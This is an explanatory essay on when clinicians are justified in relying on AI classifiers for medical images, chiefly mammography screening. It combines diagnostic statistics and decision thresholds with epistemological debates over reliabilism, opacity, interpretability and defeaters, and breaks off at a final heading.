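# When clinicians are justified in deferring to AI classifiers in medical image diagnosis

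## What does it mean for a clinician to defer to an image classifier?

A medical image classifier is a computer model that takes an image of a patient, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and outputs a category or a score for a finding or a disease. Developers train it on images whose diagnosis they already know. Clinics in the United States and Hungary and the breast screening programme of the Danish capital region use classifiers routinely (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

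A clinician defers to a classifier when she adopts its output as her own view or decision because the classifier produced it, going beyond what her own reading of the image supports. For example, a radiologist defers if she sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram but acts on a mass because the classifier marked it. She does not defer if she had already found the mass and would have acted on it anyway. Working out when deference is reasonable draws on both the statistics of diagnostic tests and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how much weight a user should give a source's verdict against her own reasons once she has recognised that the source is better placed than she is.

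### Training, scores and thresholds

Breast screening is a convenient example because its steps are well defined. In the United Kingdom, two people read each mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, or at some centres if either of them proposes a recall, a further human reading, called arbitration, decides whether she is recalled. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the effect of replacing one of the two people with a classifier built by Google.

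The training data for that classifier came from 76,142 women, most of them British and the rest American. Roughly speaking, a training program runs each image through the model, which computes a score from the pixel values and a very large set of adjustable numbers. The program compares the score with the image's label (cancer or no cancer) and shifts the numbers slightly, so that the same image would score closer to its label next time. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The numbers come to capture whatever image properties separated the two groups in the training set, whether or not a radiologist would recognise them, and nobody has to write a rule for what a tumour looks like.

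Google's classifier has three parts. One uses the four standard views of the breasts to make a prediction for the whole case, another draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the last combines the two to give each box a score. The highest box score becomes the score of the case. A case counts as positive if its score is above an operating threshold, which someone has to choose. The developer chose one for each of the two London centres in the study, using 10,000 earlier cases from each. Radiologists saw the boxes that scored above the threshold but not the scores themselves, so they could not tell how far above it each box scored.

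The usual measures of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, depend on this threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that test negative. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that for any test with a continuous score, the user can trade one for the other by moving the threshold. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a classifier with a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 96.5% at one threshold, and 58.6% and 97.8% at a higher one. The thresholds were about 9.57 and 9.71 on a ten-point score, according to a review of thirteen studies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026). This small increase lowered the share of women recalled from 4.0% to 2.7%, but the classifier missed about one in twelve of the cancers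 it had caught at the lower threshold.

Sensitivity also depends on the reference standard, which is the biopsy, follow-up or expert panel used to judge whether a reading is correct. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. These included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was read as normal, and cancers found at the next round three years later. By this standard, the combination of one human reader, the classifier and arbitration had a sensitivity of 49.2%. The same readings had a sensitivity of 92.3% for the cancers that the original screening had found.

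### What a positive and a negative call are worth

A clinician reading a classifier's output needs to know how likely that output is to be right. This probability is called the predictive value. It depends on how common the disease is, so it can't be read directly from sensitivity or specificity. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening, 80 of them have cancer, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

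| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive call | 72 | 496 | 568 |
| Negative call | 8 | 9,424 | 9,432 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The classifier catches 72 of the 80 cancers. It also flags 496 (5%) of the 9,920 healthy women. So only 72 of its 568 positive calls are right, about 13%, while 9,424 of its 9,432 negative calls are right, about 99.9%. The example is invented, but the proportions are realistic. In the study with two thresholds, 12.6% of positive calls and 99.7% of negative calls were right at the lower threshold. For the combined readings in the study by Warren and colleagues, the figures were 20.0% and 99.2%.

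If clinicians used the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on a group in which one in ten patients had the disease, two thirds of its positive calls would be right.

Both of the classifier's outputs are useful to a clinician because both greatly change the estimate of a woman's risk. A "normal" output lowers it from 8 in 1,000 to a little under 1 in 1,000, and a "suspicious" output raises it to about 127 in 1,000. Being right more often is not enough reason to trust the "normal" output and distrust the "suspicious" one, since a machine that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.2% of the time in this example and still be useless.

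Deferring to a "normal" call differs from deferring to a "suspicious" one in both its consequences and the belief it justifies. When a radiologist accepts a "suspicious" call, the woman has further tests, which will usually reveal the error if there is one. For the 496 women wrongly flagged, this means anxiety, lost time and perhaps a needless biopsy. When a radiologist accepts a "normal" call, no further tests follow. She will almost always be right, but in the eight cases where she is wrong, the cancer goes undetected until a symptom or the next screening round reveals it. She may reasonably believe from a "normal" call that the woman has no cancer, but a "suspicious" call alone justifies believing only that the chance of cancer is about one in eight.

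That figure is an average over all 568 positives, and the risk for a woman with a very high score is well above it. A clinician could use this difference if she saw the scores and they were well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases scored at 30% have the disease, and likewise for other scores. A classifier could rank patients almost perfectly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for example by stating every probability at twice its true value. Some commercial scores are not probabilities. Transpara, a widely used product, sorts examinations into bands of risk on a ten-point scale, and a score of 10 does not mean that cancer is certain.

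### How much different uses hand over

Screening programmes have found many places to put a classifier, and the amount of deference varies a great deal among them.

The lightest use of a classifier is as a prompt. It marks suspicious areas while the radiologist reads the image, and she makes the decision, but she may rely on the marks more or less than she realises. Giving them more weight than their reliability warrants is called automation bias. de Vries and colleagues tried a variant that keeps this influence out of the first reading. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the classifier's output. Further readers looked at the case, with the suspicious area marked, only if the classifier's call was positive and the first two readers' was not. This happened 1,345 times. The further readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of those had cancer. They used the output as a reason to look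 again, which is much less deferential than accepting it.

When a classifier serves as the second reader, its reading replaces one of two human opinions, and people arbitrate disagreements. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* describes the radiologist as keeping decision-making authority in such an arrangement, which is true when the two readings disagree. But when the first reader and the classifier both call the images normal, no second person looks at them, as one would have under the old system. The first reader has not deferred to anyone, since she reached her own view. The programme defers by treating the classifier's agreement as equivalent to a colleague's. Some designs also drop arbitration and recall every woman whom either the reader or the classifier calls positive. Sossavi and colleagues cite a German simulation of this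 rule in which the share of women recalled rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%, in a population whose recall rate was already unusually high.

"Triage" covers several practices that have little in common beyond sorting cases. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, lists triage software that flags suspicious cases for earlier review among the devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This software changes the order in which cases are read, but a radiologist still reads every one. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which ecancer reports enrolled over 100,000 women, one person read the mammograms that the classifier scored as low-risk and two people read those it scored as high-risk. Other schemes classify the lowest-scoring cases as normal without any human reading. One Danish simulation did this for scores below 5, automatically recalled every woman with a score above 9.989, and had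 two radiologists read the rest.

These last schemes make the classifier the sole reader for part of the population, and researchers have now tried this on patients. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists in a prospective Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot read only about a third of the examinations, leaving the classifier to read the rest alone. According to the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer (2026), cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls for further tests rose by 14.8%.

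For diabetic eye disease, the classifier can be the only reader of every patient's images. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the trial of IDx-DR, a system that reads retinal photographs in primary-care offices. In 900 patients it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and on this evidence the FDA authorised it to give a diagnosis without a clinician's interpretation, the first such authorisation in the United States. The primary-care doctor who receives the result usually cannot read a retinal photograph well enough to dispute it, so she defers almost completely. For chest X-rays in the United Kingdom, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting AI report only the normal X-rays, and finds obstacles in radiation and data-protection law and in the lack of any settled rule about who is responsible for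 an error.

### Believing, acting and adopting a policy

"Deference" can mean three different things. A clinician may believe what the classifier's output indicates about her patient. She may act on that output by recalling or not recalling the patient. She, or more often the service she works for, may also adopt a policy that outputs of a certain kind will settle cases of a certain kind.

A clinician can act on a classifier's output without judging that the output is correct. A radiologist who recalls a woman on a positive call may think, correctly, that the woman is probably healthy. A radiologist who works under a triage policy may issue a normal result for a mammogram she has never seen, in which case she has a view about the procedure but none of her own about the image.

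What connects graded belief to a yes-or-no act is a threshold, as *Rational decision making in medicine* explains. The action threshold is the probability of disease above which recalling or treating the patient does more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which goes back to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer in 1975. Let *p* be the probability of disease. Let *B* be the benefit of warranted action, which is how much better off a diseased patient is with the action than without it. Let *H* be the harm of needless action, which is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Acting has an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two are equal when

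*p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

and above that value the clinician should act. If a warranted recall does 49 times as much good as a needless recall does harm, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. (The ratio is only for illustration.) In the example of the 10,000 women, a positive call puts a woman at 13%, far above 2%, and a negative call puts her at less than 0.1%. Before anyone has read her mammogram she stands at 0.8%, so it would be wrong to recall everybody. At these values the classifier's output ought to decide the matter for a clinician who has nothing else to go on, even though most of the women she recalls will turn out to be healthy.

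The threshold for acting depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. A probability of 13% can therefore justify a recall but fall far short of justifying treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a lower threshold for testing. The doctor does nothing below this threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further testing above the upper one. A positive call from a screening classifier typically moves a woman from the lowest range to the middle one.

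The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. This holds well enough when a pathologist diagnoses cancer and the outcomes are illness and death, but Djulbegovic and colleagues show that it fails when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment. In the version of the model that allows for this, a patient who gives those harms twice the usual weight has a threshold twice as high. The action threshold, which is a probability of disease and follows from the stakes, is easy to confuse with the operating threshold, which is a point on the classifier's score that a vendor or hospital selects. A woman whose score is just above the operating threshold may have a probability of cancer below the action threshold, even when the average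 probability among positive calls is well above it.

Choosing a policy means settling such trade-offs for all patients at once. de Vries and colleagues compared 17 ways of using a single classifier, at four operating thresholds, on the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. Their main option would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% and cut the number of human readings by up to 31%. Another would have cut readings by 44% but missed one cancer that two human readers had found. They suggest that each site choose according to its priorities. Part of this evidence comes from simulation, which cannot capture how people would change their reading once the classifier was in place. It is still the right kind of evidence for choosing a policy, because a policy is judged by its results over many patients. A clinician's belief about a diagnosis concerns one patient, and the clinician may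 know something about that patient that the averages don't reflect.

### Justification and what removes it

Philosophers use "justification" for whatever makes a belief reasonable or well-founded, which a belief that is true by luck can lack. They disagree about whether the believer must be able to tell that she has it. Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, which most of them take to mean the reasons and evidence she can become aware of by reflection. Externalists hold that things outside her awareness can also matter, especially whether the process that produced the belief mostly produces true beliefs.

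The best-known case against externalism is Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, retold in Clayton Littlejohn's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expects readers to agree that this belief is unjustified, even though its source is reliable. Externalists respond with cases that support their view. In one, by Amia Srinivasan, a young woman of Arab descent leaves a dinner convinced that her polite host is racist. She is right because she unconsciously registered subtle cues, though she cannot say what they were. Many people are inclined to say that she knows her host is racist.

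A classifier can take the place of the clairvoyant power in this example. A radiologist starts work at a new hospital and accepts the classifier's calls out of habit, knowing nothing about how it was tested. If the classifier is in fact excellent, a simple externalist will count her beliefs as justified and an internalist will not. If she then reads a sound validation study, the internalist's objection becomes much weaker, because she now has a reason she can state. But that reason concerns the classifier's record, and she still doesn't know what in this image produced this call. Computational reliabilism, an externalist theory made for computer models, addresses whether a record can be enough for justification when nobody can explain the output.

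Externalism explains why justified beliefs are likely to be true, as Vahid (2017) notes in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, and this strength matters in medicine. Its standard difficulty is the victim of a deceiving demon, whose experiences are just like ours and whose beliefs seem just as justified, although nearly all of them are false. A similar problem arises if a radiologist trusts a classifier after carefully studying its validation report, unaware that someone has falsified the data. Some externalists would say that her trust is excusable but not justified, because she has done nothing blameworthy but her belief still falls short of the standard. Others accept a mixed view, on which a justified belief must both come from a reliable source and meet some internal condition. This view is still externalist, since externalists claim only that internal conditions do not alone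 determine whether a belief is justified.

A person can also lose her justification for a belief when she learns something new. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), someone may justifiably believe that a bowl labelled "sugar" contains sugar until she tastes salt in her coffee. Information that removes a justification in this way is called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main forms. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as when someone takes a distant shape for a sheep and the farmer tells her that there are no sheep in the field. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the source of the belief, but not a reason to think the belief is false, as when a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and then learns that red lamps are shining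 on them. The widgets may well be red, but she can no longer tell from how they look.

Radiologists encounter both kinds of defeater. When the Scottish readers declined to recall a woman whom the classifier had flagged, their reason in 53.6% of cases was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change. This is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence against cancer in the marked area. A radiologist would have an undercutting defeater if she were about to accept a call by Google's classifier on an image from a Siemens machine and learned that only 0.9% of the classifier's training images came from Siemens machines. She would then have a reason to rely less on the call, whichever way it went, but no new reason to think that the woman is healthy or ill.

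Both examples involve something the radiologist comes to know. Philosophers also describe propositional defeaters, which are facts that would undo her justification if she learned of them. Suppose an overnight update to the mammography machine's software has made the classifier's calls erratic, and nobody has told the radiologist. On the usual account, this fact prevents her from knowing that the patient is healthy, even if the patient is, but does not by itself make her belief unreasonable. An externalist who ties justification to reliability would say that she also lost her justification when the software was updated.

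## Can a clinician be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain?

A developer can list every number in a trained mammography classifier and every multiplication that produced a score, but the list would not tell a radiologist which features of the breast raised the score, or why they point to cancer. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque, meaning that no person can inspect and assess all the steps that led to its output. Paul Humphreys, who defined the term, contrasted computation with mathematical proof, as Durán (2025) recounts in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A mathematician can go through a proof and judge which steps the conclusion depends on, but nobody can do this for a very large computation.

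Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and he thought speed was the root of the problem. If the machine ran slowly enough, a person could in principle check each step. A radiologist's problem is worse because nobody wrote the rule that a trained classifier follows, whereas whoever writes a weather simulation knows the equations it solves. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, sees no good reason to think that the numbers in such a model encode a rule people could understand. Checking each step would confirm the arithmetic, but the radiologist still wouldn't know what the classifier was responding to. Publishing a model that the vendor had kept secret wouldn't help either.

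### The case for demanding reasons

The argument against believing an output that nobody can explain is that a diagnosis has to rest on reasons. A radiologist who suspects cancer can point to a mass with a spiky edge, and a colleague can look at the edge and disagree. An opaque classifier supplies a score and perhaps a box around part of the image, but no reason that anyone can examine. On this view, a clinician who believes the output has no reason for the diagnosis, so her belief is unjustified.

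In this form, the argument also implies that a family doctor who can't read a mammogram isn't justified in believing a radiologist's report on it. A better version allows people to rely on reasons that someone else has. Duede describes a physicist who accepts a theorem because a well-regarded mathematician proved it and reviewers checked the proof. The physicist's reasons are indirect, but they are reasons to think that somebody has direct ones. Duede adopts the philosopher John Hardwig's condition that such a chain of trust must end with a person who has the evidence. The family doctor's chain ends with a radiologist who saw the spiky edge, whereas a chain that runs through a classifier ends with a developer who knows how often the classifier has been right but can't say what in this image is evidence of cancer.

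In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) also points out a practical problem: people often know things that a model doesn't take into account, and if the model is opaque, they can't work out how much those things should change its estimate. Suppose a woman had a biopsy last year that left a scar. Her radiologist should discount the classifier's call if the classifier responded to the scar but not if it responded to something else, and the radiologist can't tell which happened.

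Rudin also rejects the usual remedy, a second model that explains the first. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would make the original unnecessary. One that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Heatmaps colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, but they don't show how the model used those parts. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

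She wants developers to instead build interpretable models, whose form is limited so that people can follow how they reach an output. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are stored parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network scores how closely the bird's head resembles a prototypical sparrow's head, does the same for the throat and feathers, and adds up the weighted scores. The network uses these comparisons to reach its output, whereas a heatmap is made afterwards.

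Rudin argues that an interpretable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, though many people assume it must be. A finite set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if that group is large and varied, it probably contains at least one that people can interpret. She therefore proposes that nobody may deploy an opaque model for high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would only require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes her rule stricter by requiring deployers to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that this would keep opaque models out of nearly all high-stakes uses.

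*IAIA-BL* (2021) describes a prototype model for mammography that classifies the edges of breast masses and uses them to predict whether a lesion is malignant. The model classified the edges as accurately as an opaque network trained on the same data. This supports Rudin, but the dataset was small and the task was much narrower than searching four views of two breasts for anything suspicious. The result does not show that an interpretable model could match a screening classifier trained on tens of thousands of women. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) reports that prototype models tend to compare large portions of an image when only a small part is relevant, and proposes a design to correct this. A radiologist also can't see why the model matched one edge to another, because the network learns what counts as similar during training.

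Even if Rudin is right about accuracy, her argument is mainly about which model a hospital should buy. A clinician whose hospital has bought an opaque model still needs to know whether she is justified in believing its output, and Hardwig's condition implies that she is not.

### The reliabilist answer

According to reliabilism, a belief can be justified even if nobody can explain the process that produced it. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) states the same condition for a person's belief at a particular time. Most people recognise a friend's voice on the telephone without knowing which qualities of the sound they are responding to, and it would be odd to call their belief unjustified.

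Humphreys took the same approach to computers. He concluded that people cannot survey large computations, so he gave up transparency as the standard and looked for justification in how often a computation represents the facts accurately. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this idea for simulations in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

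Durán and Jongsma begin with an argument against explanatory models. Let *A* be an opaque classifier and *P* a program that is supposed to reveal how *A* works. A clinician who looks at *P*'s heatmap or decision tree needs a reason to think that it represents what *A* does. If *P* is also opaque, she needs another program to explain *P*, and so on, so the problem is moved rather than solved. The argument works well against explanations added afterwards, though often the bigger problem is that nobody knows how faithful *P* is to *A*, even when *P* is as transparent as a short decision tree. The argument is much weaker against Rudin's prototype models, because there the explanation and the classifier are the same computation. Durán and Jongsma reply to Rudin only by asking whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Their worry is that interpretable models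 would be less accurate, which Rudin disputes.

Their positive claim is that a clinician may believe an output because a reliable algorithm produced it. They borrow a formal statement from Durán and Formanek, which compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process produces them) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier success was luck)

This explains why reliability is worth having, since unlike luck it carries over to the next case. But the inequality would hold even for a classifier only slightly better than chance, so it doesn't determine how reliable a classifier must be for a clinician to be justified in believing its output.

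Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and he defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. He treats reliability as a propensity, which depends on how the algorithm would do across an appropriate range of cases and not only on its past record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes the same view, with fracture detection as one of its examples. On this view, a classifier that got its first ten X-rays right by luck was never reliable. Whether a classifier counts as reliable can depend on the range chosen, since it may do well on mammograms in general and badly on those of very dense breasts. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the range the generality problem.

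Defining reliability as being "true most of the time" works poorly for screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, only 13% of positive calls were right, so the definition correctly implies that nobody could justifiably believe that a flagged woman has cancer. But it also counts the useless machine that calls every mammogram normal as reliable. We can solve this problem by making the output a probability and defining reliability as calibration together with the ability to tell diseased from healthy cases. The radiologist can then also justifiably believe that the flagged woman's risk is about 13%, which is what she needs to know to decide whether to recall the woman.

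### What would show that a classifier is reliable?

Computational reliabilism uses "reliability indicators", the methods and practices that support the claim that an algorithm is reliable, because an output alone doesn't show this. Durán and Jongsma take four from the work on simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They suggest adding transparency as another, useful but not sufficient on its own. Durán's restatement groups a longer list into technical performance, scientific practice and what he calls the social construction of reliability. The mammography examples below are illustrations.

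| Indicator | What it could be for a mammography classifier |
|---|---|
| *Technical performance* | |
| Verification | Checks that the software reads each manufacturer's files correctly, never swaps left and right, and computes the score as designed |
| Validation | Comparison of its calls with biopsies and follow-up in women whose images played no part in training |
| Robustness analysis | Tests of whether scores hold steady when exposure, positioning or image compression changes slightly |
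| History of implementations | Logged results from other screening centres, including failures and withdrawals |
| *Scientific practice* | |
| Expert knowledge | Radiologists' and pathologists' part in choosing the images, defining "cancer" for the labels and judging the errors |
| Integration with existing knowledge | Evidence that the marked areas contain masses, distortions or calcium deposits of kinds that pathologists link to cancer |
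| *Social construction of reliability* | |
| Scrutiny by others | Replication by independent teams, clinical trials, and open debate about which errors a programme can tolerate |

Durán uses a notorious 2016 study to argue that accuracy alone is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which means that when it scored one criminal and one non-criminal picked at random, it ranked them correctly about 95% of the time. (Durán reads the figure less strictly, as about 95% of faces classified correctly.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal,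 because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected faces to either.

A strict reliabilist could reach the same verdict without the extra indicators. The network was accurate on one collection of photographs, which is poor evidence of how it would do on others, and Durán himself doubts that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. For the reliabilist, scientific knowledge matters because it helps people judge whether a test result will hold elsewhere. A classifier also has a much firmer basis in mammography than in identifying criminals from their faces, because tumours change how breast tissue absorbs X-rays and a biopsy gives the label "cancer" a basis that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the image.

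Other examples show problems that the remaining indicators can help detect. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine tested its software poorly, and patients received overdoses. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He also discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but only because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. A doctor could justifiably believe that an asthmatic patient who received that care would probably survive, but she would have been badly wrong to infer that the patient needed less of it.

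Durán concedes that he has no method for weighing the indicators or settling conflicts between them. This is a serious gap because if a classifier has an excellent validation study but its scores change when a technician repositions the breast, a hospital cannot use the theory to decide which fact should prevail. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* finds that the theory, as it stands, is not enough to settle disagreements between doctors and machines. Someone must be able to compare the reliability of the doctor and the machine before a hospital can apply the obvious rule of following the more reliable one.

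### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long used treatments they can't explain, and the philosopher Alex John London uses this fact to defend opaque AI systems. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) sets out his argument and opposes it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing how it works, and doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone discovered its mechanism. Clinicians' own judgments are often just as hard to explain. London thinks that being able to explain a result matters less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate.

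Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This theory was plausible and easy to explain, but clinical trials showed it was false.

The comparison with lithium is imperfect. Randomised trials show that lithium causes patients to improve, whereas a validation study shows only that a classifier's calls tend to agree with biopsies. But agreement is what matters for a diagnosis. A spiky edge on a mammogram helps with diagnosis because it is a sign of cancer, even though it doesn't cause it. Finding out whether using the classifier makes patients better off does require a trial, and screening programmes have begun to run such trials. A more troubling difference is that every lithium tablet contains the same substance,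 so a doctor knows what she is repeating when she prescribes it again. A classifier repeats the same calculation on images that vary in many ways, and she may not know which variations matter.

London's conclusion is most disputed where accuracy and interpretability conflict. If an interpretable model had a sensitivity of 85% and an opaque one 90%, at equal specificity, choosing the interpretable one would mean missing 12 instead of 8 of the 80 cancers among the 10,000 women. Some writers have described the preference for interpretability as a possible "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. An earlier draft of the paper argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. The extra accuracy saves nobody if clinicians ignore the better classifier, which is a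 good reason for a developer to care about interpretability but does not show that the clinicians would be right to ignore it. Rudin's answer is that the conflict seldom arises. Whether that is true for whole mammograms is an empirical question, which the comparison of mass edges does not settle.

### Must the clinician know that the classifier is reliable?

On Durán's definition, a radiologist who accepts a reliable classifier's outputs out of habit is justified, even though, like Norman the clairvoyant, she has no evidence that her source is reliable. Many people will reasonably find this hard to accept, because if the hospital had bought a bad classifier, its outputs would have looked just as convincing to her and she would have accepted them just as readily.

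Computational reliabilists do not always hold to the pure externalist view. Durán and Jongsma say that reliability "provides reasons for trusting" an algorithm's results, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes the theory as requiring that a system be demonstrably reliable, which means that its reliability must be demonstrated to someone. The indicators in the table seem to be both good practices that help make a classifier reliable and evidence that it is reliable. A validation report that a radiologist has not read can help make the classifier reliable, but it cannot give the radiologist evidence of that reliability.

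The reliabilist can sensibly grant the critic this point and require some access to the evidence. This does little to weaken the reliabilist's position on opacity, because the evidence a clinician needs consists of test results, records of use and known failures, all of which she can examine even if the model is unreadable. She can learn that a classifier found 90% of the cancers in a sample like her own patients without understanding its internal calculations. She still can't get the direct reason that Hardwig's condition requires, but a well-tested frequency is evidence about her patient, even though it doesn't describe the edge of the mass. A doctor who believes a pregnancy test after forgetting the chemistry behind it is in much the same position.

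### Can test results stand in for an understanding of the instrument?

The pregnancy test raises a further objection, because somebody does understand its chemistry. Duede argues that people can't trust a trained network on any of the grounds on which they trust scientific instruments or experts.

He divides instruments by whether their readings depend on a physical process or on theory. A Geiger counter relies on a physical process. A charged particle passing through the gas in its tube knocks an electron loose, which frees more electrons, until there is a measurable charge. Users needn't know the theory. Alchemists tested acids with litmus long before anyone had a concept of pH, and early astronomers improved their telescopes without a satisfactory account of refraction. They could rely on the physical process as long as they stayed within conditions they had tested. A computer simulation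 relies on theory. Its users trust it because they know which equations it solves, which mathematical methods it uses and when those methods are valid.

According to Duede, a trained network's output is a mathematical function of its input, with no direct causal link to the world, and nobody knows what principles the function embodies. People also can't trust the network as they trust an expert, because they can't examine whatever reasons it might have. The remaining basis for trust is its record on test images, which Duede considers inadequate alone. Developers can train many networks that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and unusual cases may be much more common in the world than a test sample suggests.

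*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which three networks sorted brain scans by degree of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. A program that estimates which regions of a scan influenced an output picked out partly different regions for each network. The program only approximates the networks, so the difference may be partly due to the approximation. But if the networks did rely on different regions, a change in how hospitals take the scans could affect one network and not another, and nobody could have predicted this from the accuracy figures.

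Relying on validation results therefore means assuming that future images will resemble the test images in the ways that matter. Physics supports the corresponding assumption for a Geiger counter. But Duede overstates the contrast between a Geiger counter and a classifier of medical images. X-rays pass through the breast, and denser tissue absorbs more of them, so a physical process connects the tumour to the pixels. The classifier then applies a fixed calculation to those pixels. The missing knowledge is which property of the pixels drives the result. Users of litmus lacked similar knowledge and made up for it by testing, but their task was easier because far fewer things can vary in a drop of liquid than in a mammogram.

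This makes Duede's objection a reason for broader testing, not a proof that testing can't justify belief. A single accuracy figure from one hospital is weak support, and results from many hospitals, machines and groups of women are much stronger, especially if someone has looked for the conditions under which the classifier fails. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on trained networks, though he thinks the justification is of a new kind. He sees promise in experiments that study the networks' behaviour as scientists study any other object. Durán's indicators already include robustness analysis, so his view and Duede's are closer than their conclusions suggest.

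### Rare but terrible errors

Humphreys, a reliabilist, raised a difficulty for reliabilism. Suppose a classifier with an excellent record calls a mammogram normal when it shows a large mass that any trainee would see. One miss hardly changes its sensitivity. Yet Humphreys held that errors, however rare, can be so serious that people should stop regarding their source as reliable. A radiologist who made such a mistake would likewise lose her colleagues' trust, because it would suggest that she doesn't know what she is looking at.

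Durán responds that such errors show that an indicator was missing, wrong, or inadequate for changed conditions. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets appeared under her name, and nobody had checked whether it could tell their prescriptions from hers. Durán distinguishes systematic errors like this from random ones, which he regards as bad luck and compatible with reliability. He proposes testing for the difference by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic.

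A classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same score every time it is run on the same file, so if rerunning it were the test, almost every miss would count as systematic. A better test would use a second exposure of the same breast, or images of similar masses in other women. If the classifier finds those masses, the radiologist has learned of one strange failure. If it misses them too, she has an undercutting defeater (a reason to doubt that its output is reliable evidence) for its "normal" calls on women with masses of that kind. She would not yet have one for its calls on tiny calcium deposits, where its record may be as good as before. Humphreys's all-or-nothing verdict seems too severe, but he is right that a count of errors leaves out what kind of errors they are.

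### Does medical authority require more than being right?

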